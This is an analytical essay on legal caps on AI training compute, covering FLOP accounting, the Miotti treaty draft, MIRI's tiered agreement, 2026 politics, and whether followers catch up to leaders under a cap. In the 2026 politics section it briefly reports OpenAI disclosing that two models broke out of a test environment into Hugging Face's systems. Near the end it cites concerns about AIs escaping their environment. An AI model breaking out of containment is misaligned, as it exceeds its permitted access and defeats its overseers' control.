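# AI Compute Caps That Tier, Fall, Rise or Follow the Frontier, and What They Do About Developers Who Catch Up

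## What a compute cap is and where the idea stands

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whatever the model's purpose. Caps have been proposed because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and some capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dangerous. A cap would hold the most advanced models near a known size while researchers learn how to control larger ones.

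The simplest compute cap is one fixed limit for all developers. Other versions set different limits for different developers, lower the limit over time, raise it in agreed steps, or tie it to the most advanced model at the time. All of these caps need a unit for measuring compute.

### Counting the computation

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the (often many billions of) numbers that determine its output. The work is arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second. The total follows from four quantities:

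$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running flat out for a week, it performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Real runs fall short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and utilization is the fraction of the peak that they achieve. Suppose a developer has 10,000 A100s, gets 40% utilization out of them (an assumed but ordinary figure) and trains for 93 days, or about 8 million seconds:

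$$10{,}000 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (8.0 \times 10^{6}) \approx 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

An outsider who knows the number and type of chips in a data center and how long a training run lasted can estimate the compute used by guessing the utilization. The difference between 30% and 50% utilization changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. That hardly matters while legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it would matter a good deal to a developer training at 90% of a cap.

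A cap would also have to specify which operations count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers (post-training). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that regulators would have to re-measure every time somebody refined the model again. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act instead counts all the compute that goes into improving the model before release. For a cap, the European rule looks better. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and developers have put far more compute into post-training since 2024. If a cap didn't count post-training, a developer at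 the limit could keep improving its model by spending more compute there.

### Why regulators measure compute at all

Compute caps use compute as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a rough proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler still defend the measure, mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, while a regulator can still act. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

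Scaling laws link compute to capability. These empirical curves relate a model's training compute to its error in predicting data, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. This link also makes a compute threshold hard to dodge, since a developer who uses less compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model. There are exceptions, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year.

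Heim and Koessler therefore argue that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which precautions the developer must take. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine this, though they allow a compute threshold to trigger precautionary measures if the regulator can withdraw them when they prove unnecessary. Their argument counts against caps, which rely on this crude measure alone to decide whether a model may be built. If a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on evaluations, whereas a cap prevents the model from being built at all. A cap also allows a dangerous model that falls just under the limit.

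Defenders of caps have a decent reply, which comes partly from Heim and Koessler. Capability tests need a model to test. If the worry is that training certain models is itself unsafe, or that someone will steal or misuse them soon after, a rule based on test results comes too late, and compute is one of the few things anyone can measure before training. How persuasive this is depends on how dangerous one thinks an untested model can be while it is still inside its developer's data center. Someone who thinks most of the harm comes after release has little reason to accept a limit as blunt as a compute cap.

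### Caps and reporting thresholds

The compute thresholds already in law are reporting thresholds, so a developer that crosses one takes on duties but is still free to train. Under the EU's AI Act, as Heim and Koessler describe it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

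American states have since passed laws of their own. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model.

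Some of the legislators involved evidently think such duties are not enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models in existence) asked the leading companies to coordinate on slowing down, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Their request suggests that their own statutes do not already limit the pace.

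### A treaty draft from 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the clearest picture of what an actual cap might look like, because it sets out a treaty article by article. The draft borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another AI treaty proposal from the same year. It was an early attempt to put a global ban based on compute into legal language.

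It sets two compute thresholds. Above the "Danger Threshold" of $10^{21}$ FLOP, states must make developers show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Above the "Moratorium Threshold" of $10^{24}$ FLOP, states must prohibit all AI systems, civilian and military. A separate clause bans human-level AI at any amount of compute. The thresholds are easier to understand as numbers of chips, using the same assumptions as the worked example.

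| Training compute | A100s needed to reach it in 93 days | Source of the line | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 1 | Miotti's Danger Threshold | Safeguards and audits |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 1,000 | Miotti's Moratorium Threshold | Prohibition |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 10,000 | EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation, incident reports |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 100,000 | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Notification, sharing of test results |

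The draft would therefore have banned models at a tenth of the size at which EU scrutiny begins. It would also have banned "deployment, transfer, possession and use", so a company that had already trained a larger model would have had to give it up. Most later discussion of caps is about a milder law that stops new training runs but lets leaders keep the models they have. The difference matters a great deal to the developers behind them, because the draft would have forced leaders back to the cap, whereas the milder law would leave them at or above it while others approach.

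Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, whereas the A100's headline speed, used in the calculation above, is for 16-bit operations, which are less precise and much faster. Read literally, the ban would not cover a run that used only 16-bit arithmetic. A one-line redraft could fix this, but a legal cap's effectiveness would depend on such details.

Under Miotti's treaty, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium line, and the text recognizes that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. Only the summary at the front states that both thresholds will have to come down over time, and the articles contain no schedule or formula for lowering them. An international agency would have the power to adjust the thresholds and could also lift the moratorium given "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely. But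 the treaty only obliges states to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency, so for some time after ratification the parties could review the cap every year with no clear authority to change it.

### The politics of 2026

For a few years this was a subject for policy specialists, until employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Days before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

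The signers of the open letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not mention a compute cap or any number. The letter is therefore evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow development, but it doesn't show which way they would choose. A tally that thezvi quotes put the signers at about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The list was still growing a few days later, when Willison (2026) gave the count as 1,324.

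One signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, but neither government has shown much interest in one that limits training. On September 12 Amodei went beyond the letter and said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump dismissed the idea the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that some regulation was necessary, without giving specifics, but said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

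Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese readout had a single line on AI, which said in effect that it should stay under human control. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most concrete result came secondhand and concerned the use of models, not their training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that involves AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

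The US government does restrict compute through export controls, but these slow the country that is behind and leave the leading companies free to continue, whereas a cap stops the leading companies first. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

The leading developers want a common rule because none of them can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as the consensus among American developers in July. A cap that binds all the leaders on the same day would address that worry, at least as far as they fear one another, but it would not at first constrain a developer further back. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold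 a year. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would reach the limit in roughly 20 months. Under a cap as low as Miotti's, a developer starting from nothing could reach it in three months with a thousand A100s.

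## How followers catch up under a fixed cap

A developer that reaches the cap can use as much training compute as any leader, but its model will probably still be worse, because the leaders know better ways to train. How far behind it stays depends on how fast training methods improve and how long the improvements take to reach everyone else.

### The gap between developers at the cap

Researchers express improvements in methods as gains in effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, in which an innovation is measured by the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without it. If a new method lets a developer reach the same test scores with half the compute, the developer's effective compute has doubled, even though it owns the same chips.

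Suppose a fixed cap of $C$ FLOP takes effect today and efficiency grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years, a leader that trains at the cap with the latest methods has effective compute of $C \times g^{t}$. A follower that also trains at the cap, but gets each method $L$ years late, has $C \times g^{t-L}$. The gap between them is

$$\frac{C \times g^{t}}{C \times g^{t-L}} = g^{L}$$

Both $C$ and $t$ cancel out, so the gap doesn't widen as the years pass, and it is the same under a high cap as under a low one. A leader free to use ten times the follower's compute would instead be ahead by $10 \times g^{L}$. With a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP and a lag of half a year, the numbers come out like this:

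| | $g = 3$ | $g = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effective compute after two years at the cap | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Follower's effective compute at that time | $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Gap under the cap | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Gap if the leader uses ten times the follower's compute | 17 times | 32 times |
| Time for the follower to match the leader's current model, under the cap | 6 months | 6 months |
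| The same, if the leader uses ten times the follower's compute | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

The last row assumes the follower's compute stays constant, so the follower must make up the factor of ten through better methods alone.

Faster progress in methods helps a follower match a particular model, but it also leaves the follower further behind a leader that keeps improving. At $g = 60$, the top of the published range, a half-year lag puts the follower behind by a factor of 7.7, nearly as much as the tenfold compute advantage that the cap removed. So a fixed cap brings developers close to parity only if methods improve slowly or spread quickly. At $g = 10$, a leader that kept its methods to itself for a full year would regain a tenfold advantage.

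The formula also leaves out models trained before the cap. If a leader may keep running a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, new models under a $10^{24}$ cap need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to match it. That takes about four years at $g = 3$ and two years at $g = 10$, and followers need that time plus their lag. Until then, the new models converge with one another under the cap, but the old model stays ahead of them all.

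### How fast methods improve and spread

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The low end is close to the factor of 2.8 that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes for language models, equivalent to compute requirements halving every eight months. It is also close to an older result for image recognition, cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), in which compute requirements halved every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

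A recent experiment found an even lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these make a factor of 44 in six years, or only about 1.9 a year.

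These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han tested only public pretraining methods, so their results leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened, and any methods the leading companies kept secret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. An estimate based on the capability of finished models will therefore be higher than one based on pretraining alone, especially for recent years.

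Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help only in large training runs and do little, or even harm, in small ones. In his invented example, one design gives a 1.1-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at $10^{25}$. If that pattern is common, small experiments understate progress at the frontier, and frontier estimates overstate the $g$ that developers would get under a low cap. Data may show the opposite pattern, since Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. There is no good estimate of $g$ for models held at $10^{24}$ FLOP, even ignoring the possibility that a cap would slow the search for better methods.

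The newest data come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's base models (models before post-training) in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, here OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

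This does not show that $g$ rose sevenfold, because a developer can lower its loss by using more compute as well as by using it better, and a cap would forbid using more. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks the jump is mostly catching up, because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research to several larger runs in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text up, but he still thinks the acceleration is real. He is probably right, but estimating $g$ requires separating the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs, and the published figures don't allow this.

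The lag $L$ is even harder to observe. The usual evidence is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, take to match the best proprietary ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often takes less than a year. Part of that delay is due to open-weight developers' smaller compute budgets, so methods alone probably spread faster. Half a year is a reasonable guess for $L$.

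### Which routes a training cap counts

Followers can also catch up in ways that have little to do with learning the leaders' methods, and a cap on training compute covers only some of them.

| Route | Does a cap on training compute count it? | Accounting rule that would count it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Yes, since the cap counts operations and not dollars | None needed |
| Published or leaked methods | No | Multiply FLOP by an efficiency factor, or allow only listed methods |
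| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Only the student's own training | Add the compute that generated the outputs, or a share of the teacher's training compute |
| Building on open weights | Only the new training, if the cap applies to each run | Add the compute already spent on the downloaded model |
| Extra post-training | Depends on the definition of training | Count every stage, or set a separate limit for post-training |
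| More computation when the model runs | No | Limit the compute per task |

As chips get cheaper, followers can afford to train at the cap, but nobody is allowed past it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap costs around a million dollars. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the cost of reaching the cap would fall to about half a million dollars in two years.

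Counting better methods is much harder. A regulator could multiply each run's FLOP by an efficiency factor, but it would have to choose the factor, and after one year the figures of 3 and 60 differ by a factor of 20. MIRI's draft restricts the methods instead. Developers would have to declare runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and monitors would probably check them against a whitelist of algorithms from before the agreement. If this worked, it would hold $g$ close to 1 for legal runs above that threshold. But monitors would have to know what code a developer is running, which gives up one of the main advantages of counting compute: a cloud company can confirm the total without seeing the code.

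Distillation raises a different accounting problem, which is how much of the teacher model's compute to count toward the student's total. Suppose a leader's model, using 100 billion parameters per token, writes 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of training material for a follower. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this takes $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.2% of a $10^{24}$ cap, so counting it would make almost no difference. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would make it illegal to distill any model trained at the cap, because the student's total would exceed the limit before its own training began. A rule could count a share of that compute, but there is no obvious way to set the share, and a developer that distills a model through a paid service may not know how much compute went into it.

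If every model is under the cap, distillation mainly shortens $L$ by giving the student some of the benefit of the leader's newer methods without revealing what they are. Distillation matters more while leaders still run larger models from before the cap, because the student then benefits from compute it could not legally use itself.

US officials have accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the companies' progress this explains, but some public evidence suggests it doesn't explain all of it. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists training techniques that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have published and that a developer can't get by copying another model's answers, including new ways of dividing a model into specialized parts and of keeping long training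 runs stable.

Open weights let a follower skip most of the training. MIRI's post gives rough training compute figures of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download either model, and both are above MIRI's cap. Its draft lets people keep using such models and add up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of post-training, about 2% of what gpt-oss-120B has already had. So a follower with almost no chips could start from a model trained with more compute than any new run could legally use. For new models, a cap on each run would also let one developer use $10^{24}$ FLOP and publish the weights, and another use $10^{24}$ more to train the same model further. To prevent this, a regulator would need to keep a running total of the compute used to train a model as its weights pass from one developer to the next.

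How much a compute cap slows progress depends on whether it counts post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect more generally by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for all developers, freezing pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to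 the leading proprietary models under an actual limit.

Pachocki has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A compute cap that counted only pretraining would also miss reinforcement learning, but the EU's method includes it by counting all training compute.

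Even a total of that kind leaves out computation at run time. Gundlach and colleagues use a model in which doubling either training compute or inference compute (the compute used to run a model) and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. On that assumption, a developer at the cap could get the effect of a tenfold larger training run by letting its model compute ten times as long. It would bear the extra cost on every answer, which makes sense for a few valuable problems but much less for a free chatbot. Developers with the most chips could do this most, so it may help the leaders more than the followers. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if it made permitted models dangerous, although that much inference may be practical only in large data centers that they would already be watching.

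All of these rules would need developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States under its revoked order, and Britain all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check whether a developer had used distillation, fine-tuning or a run split across several sites to get round a threshold.

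### What the cap takes from the leaders

Without a cap, better efficiency doesn't by itself let followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost more than \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 in 2021. Many more people could afford that accuracy in 2021, but anyone who still had \$1,000 could train something better. Large investors therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and they have more advanced ones by the time others reach it. They have also increased their budgets much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about \$4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to \$100 million by 2023.

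A cap changes the performance effect and leaves the access effect mostly alone. In Pilz and colleagues' notation, an investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations, and algorithms $f_a$ turn those operations into performance $p$. A cap limits the middle step:

$$p = f_a\big(\min(f_h(i),\, C)\big)$$

Once a leader has reached $C$, neither a larger budget nor cheaper chips will improve its model. Better algorithms still will, but they will do the same for any other developer at the cap as soon as that developer gets them. Followers below the cap still benefit from both cheaper chips and better algorithms. The remaining performance effect still improves models, but it no longer favors the developer that can spend the most.

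Pilz and colleagues describe something similar for tasks with a performance ceiling. In reading handwritten digits, for example, software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and everyone else could then catch up. A compute cap limits training compute but sets no ceiling on performance, which keeps rising at the cap as methods improve. Followers therefore get closer to the leaders while all of them become more capable.

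*Meek Models* argues that much of this convergence would happen without any cap. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose training budget stays at \$1,000 with one whose budget grows about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times). Loss falls with effective compute $E$ according to a published scaling law:

$$\text{loss} = 1070 \times E^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

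The exponent is small, so each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but with these growth rates its advantage peaks about 3.3 years after the fixed budget was state of the art and then shrinks, even though its lead in compute keeps growing. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the peak comes at around ten years.

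The real-world evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that commercial models in a fixed low price range had closed in remarkably fast on the best available models. That finding concerns the cost of using a model. For training, their only measure was the number of parameters, and by that measure the gap looked constant or even growing.

Using the same scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. At that rate, the uncapped leader in the worked example, with 17 times the follower's effective compute, would make about 36% fewer errors than the follower. The capped leader, with 1.7 times as much, would make about 8% fewer.

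Counting errors on a fixed test makes followers look better than some other measures do, though. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which all three *Meek Models* authors also worked on, qualifies the earlier result. It compares two hypothetical software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and cares about how often it is right. That rate can't exceed 100%, so cheap and expensive models eventually look alike to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can do reliably. Task length has no upper bound, so a developer whose compute grows faster can keep extending its lead forever.

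A cap would stop that. Its effect on the gap is more dependable in this respect than that of diminishing returns, because effective compute grows at the same rate for every developer at the cap. If the length of task a model can handle follows a power law in effective compute, the leader's models can handle longer tasks than the follower's by a constant ratio, so followers don't catch up on that measure but do stop falling further behind.

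Small gaps can still matter where only the winner gains. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster is enough to win. Gundlach and colleagues exempt adversarial settings like this from their argument.

### What can keep a gap open

The weakest assumption in the formula is that leaders' methods reach everyone else on a regular schedule. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. By then, according to Pilz and colleagues, advances in efficiency spread mainly when employees moved between companies. If a leader's private methods improved tenfold a year and its followers' improved threefold, the gap between them at the cap would grow by a factor of 3.3 every year and pass 10 in just under two years. A cap would probably also make leaders more secretive, since better methods would be almost the only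 way left to beat a rival's model.

Data can also keep a leader ahead. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed over three times as much as better model design. Their datasets were public, but a company can keep its own private, and employees who change jobs can't carry a dataset in their heads the way they can an idea. Talent may matter somewhat less under a cap than it does now. Large runs are hard to engineer, and Patel and Han think much of the research on model design went into making them possible. A follower training at $10^{24}$ FLOP doesn't have to solve the problems that arise with hundreds of thousands of chips.

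The leaders' surplus chips worry me less as trainers of one big model than as a laboratory.

A cap on the size of each run doesn't limit the number of runs. On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 A100s take 93 days to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a leader with 100,000 of them could do a hundred such runs at once, while a follower with 1,000 could do only one. The leader could therefore test far more ideas at the full permitted scale, including methods that fail in small tests but work in larger ones. It could also use the chips to run models that do research, and Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Only a limit on a developer's total compute, including experiments and inference as well as the final training run, would cover these uses.

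## Tiered caps with different limits for different runs and developers

A single limit on each run is the same for every developer, however many other runs they can afford. A tiered cap sets several limits. The tiers can depend on the size of the run, so that small runs are unrestricted, larger ones need permission and the largest are illegal.

Caps can also differ by type of developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They are writing about regulation generally, but the idea also applies to caps. A rule that applies to a whole company can count everything the company does with its chips, including the experiments and inference that a limit on single runs misses. The drawback is that a company too small to be covered can train any model it can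 afford.

Tiers can also be set by country, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them. The United States has also used country tiers for AI chip sales. Under an AI treaty, the main division would be between members, who accept the limits, and everyone else.

### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft of November 2025 is mainly a cap with tiers by size of run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these rules:

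| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed if declared, approved and monitored |
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned, including for older models |
| Using a model that predates the agreement | Allowed at any size |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in an unmonitored cluster | Banned |
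| Specialized training, for example for medicine or self-driving cars | Open to special authorization |

MIRI's *Summary* sets strict conditions for the middle tier. A developer would have to give an international technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the run's compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the body could examine the partly trained model and pause training. The body could also revise the thresholds, though either country could veto the change. A follower in a third country would therefore need permission from the United States and China, whose companies are ahead, even for a run a hundred times smaller than the cap.

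The limit on chips is there to make the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100, cost about \$500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would need 730 days to reach the cap, which implies about $10^{15}$ operations per second from each chip:

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times (6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}) \approx 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

At that speed, though, the same cluster reaches $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week and $10^{23}$ in 73 days. So the chip limit makes breaking the ban slow but doesn't prevent undeclared runs in the middle tier. Ten such clusters working together could reach the cap in 73 days, though the agreement would make this harder by restricting research on distributed training. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as sixteen chips.

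### Why MIRI's limit is so low

By one estimate that MIRI quotes, about 30 models had been trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025, ten times the proposed cap. MIRI does not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the cap below them mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and scaling laws don't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff, where the right response is to brake.

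Uncertainty is a good reason to stop soon, but improving methods better explain why new models should be smaller than ones people are already using. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later. If efficiency triples each year, a $10^{24}$ FLOP run would by then be equivalent to a run of 3 to $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with 2025 methods, which is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1. The margin also guards against people who keep improving methods in secret after the agreement bans such research.

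A low cap would be harder to police than a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, because a run on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than a run on 100,000. MIRI gave this difficulty little weight.

The more serious objection is that the agreement would forgo a great deal of useful AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, and add that the agreement would also give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think these losses are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks a cap at $10^{26}$ would remove most of the risk, will think the agreement gives up far too much.

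Existing models would stay in use, which reduces the loss considerably. Hospitals and programmers would keep the tools they had but miss out on better ones. This exemption may be unfair to developers who have no such model. It would also cover more models the longer the agreement is delayed, since each frontier model released before it takes effect would remain legal. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control inference as well.

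The exceptions for specialized training would recover some of the lost benefits. They would be fairly safe for a system that only reads scans or steers a car, but harder to police for a general language model that its developer describes as a medical tool. The inspectors would have to judge what a model can do from its code and data before it is finished, and compute limits are used because that is difficult.

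### Higher limits and other conditions

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap, along with a limit on the rate of inference, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Its *Appendixes* set the limits at $10^{27}$ FLOP for training and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for running a system. At the speed used in MIRI's calculation, about 100,000 H100s would reach the second limit. Below the two limits, Aguirre sorts systems into tiers with different safety standards by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are.

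The inference limit covers the run-time computation that a training cap misses. It applies to a system of connected models and software, so its effect depends heavily on what counts as one system. A company could run ten copies of a model, each just under the limit, and have them exchange results by email. Aguirre's accounting method traces every computation that could have changed a given output. Taken literally, the method would count the copies' computation together and include the teacher model's work in distillation, but it would be very hard to audit across companies.

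Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. If efficiency tripled each year, developers at MIRI's cap would need 6.3 years to match a $10^{27}$ model built with today's methods, or three years if it rose tenfold annually. Part of the difference between the limits comes from a disagreement about how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI also wants to freeze methods, which would make its limit last longer. A limit of $10^{27}$ would cause little or no slowdown until developers reached it.

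*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with what AI systems must not be able to do. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's four conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. Compute is a plausible proxy for general intelligence but a poor one for the other three conditions. For example, a fairly small model might be able to escape from a badly secured server.

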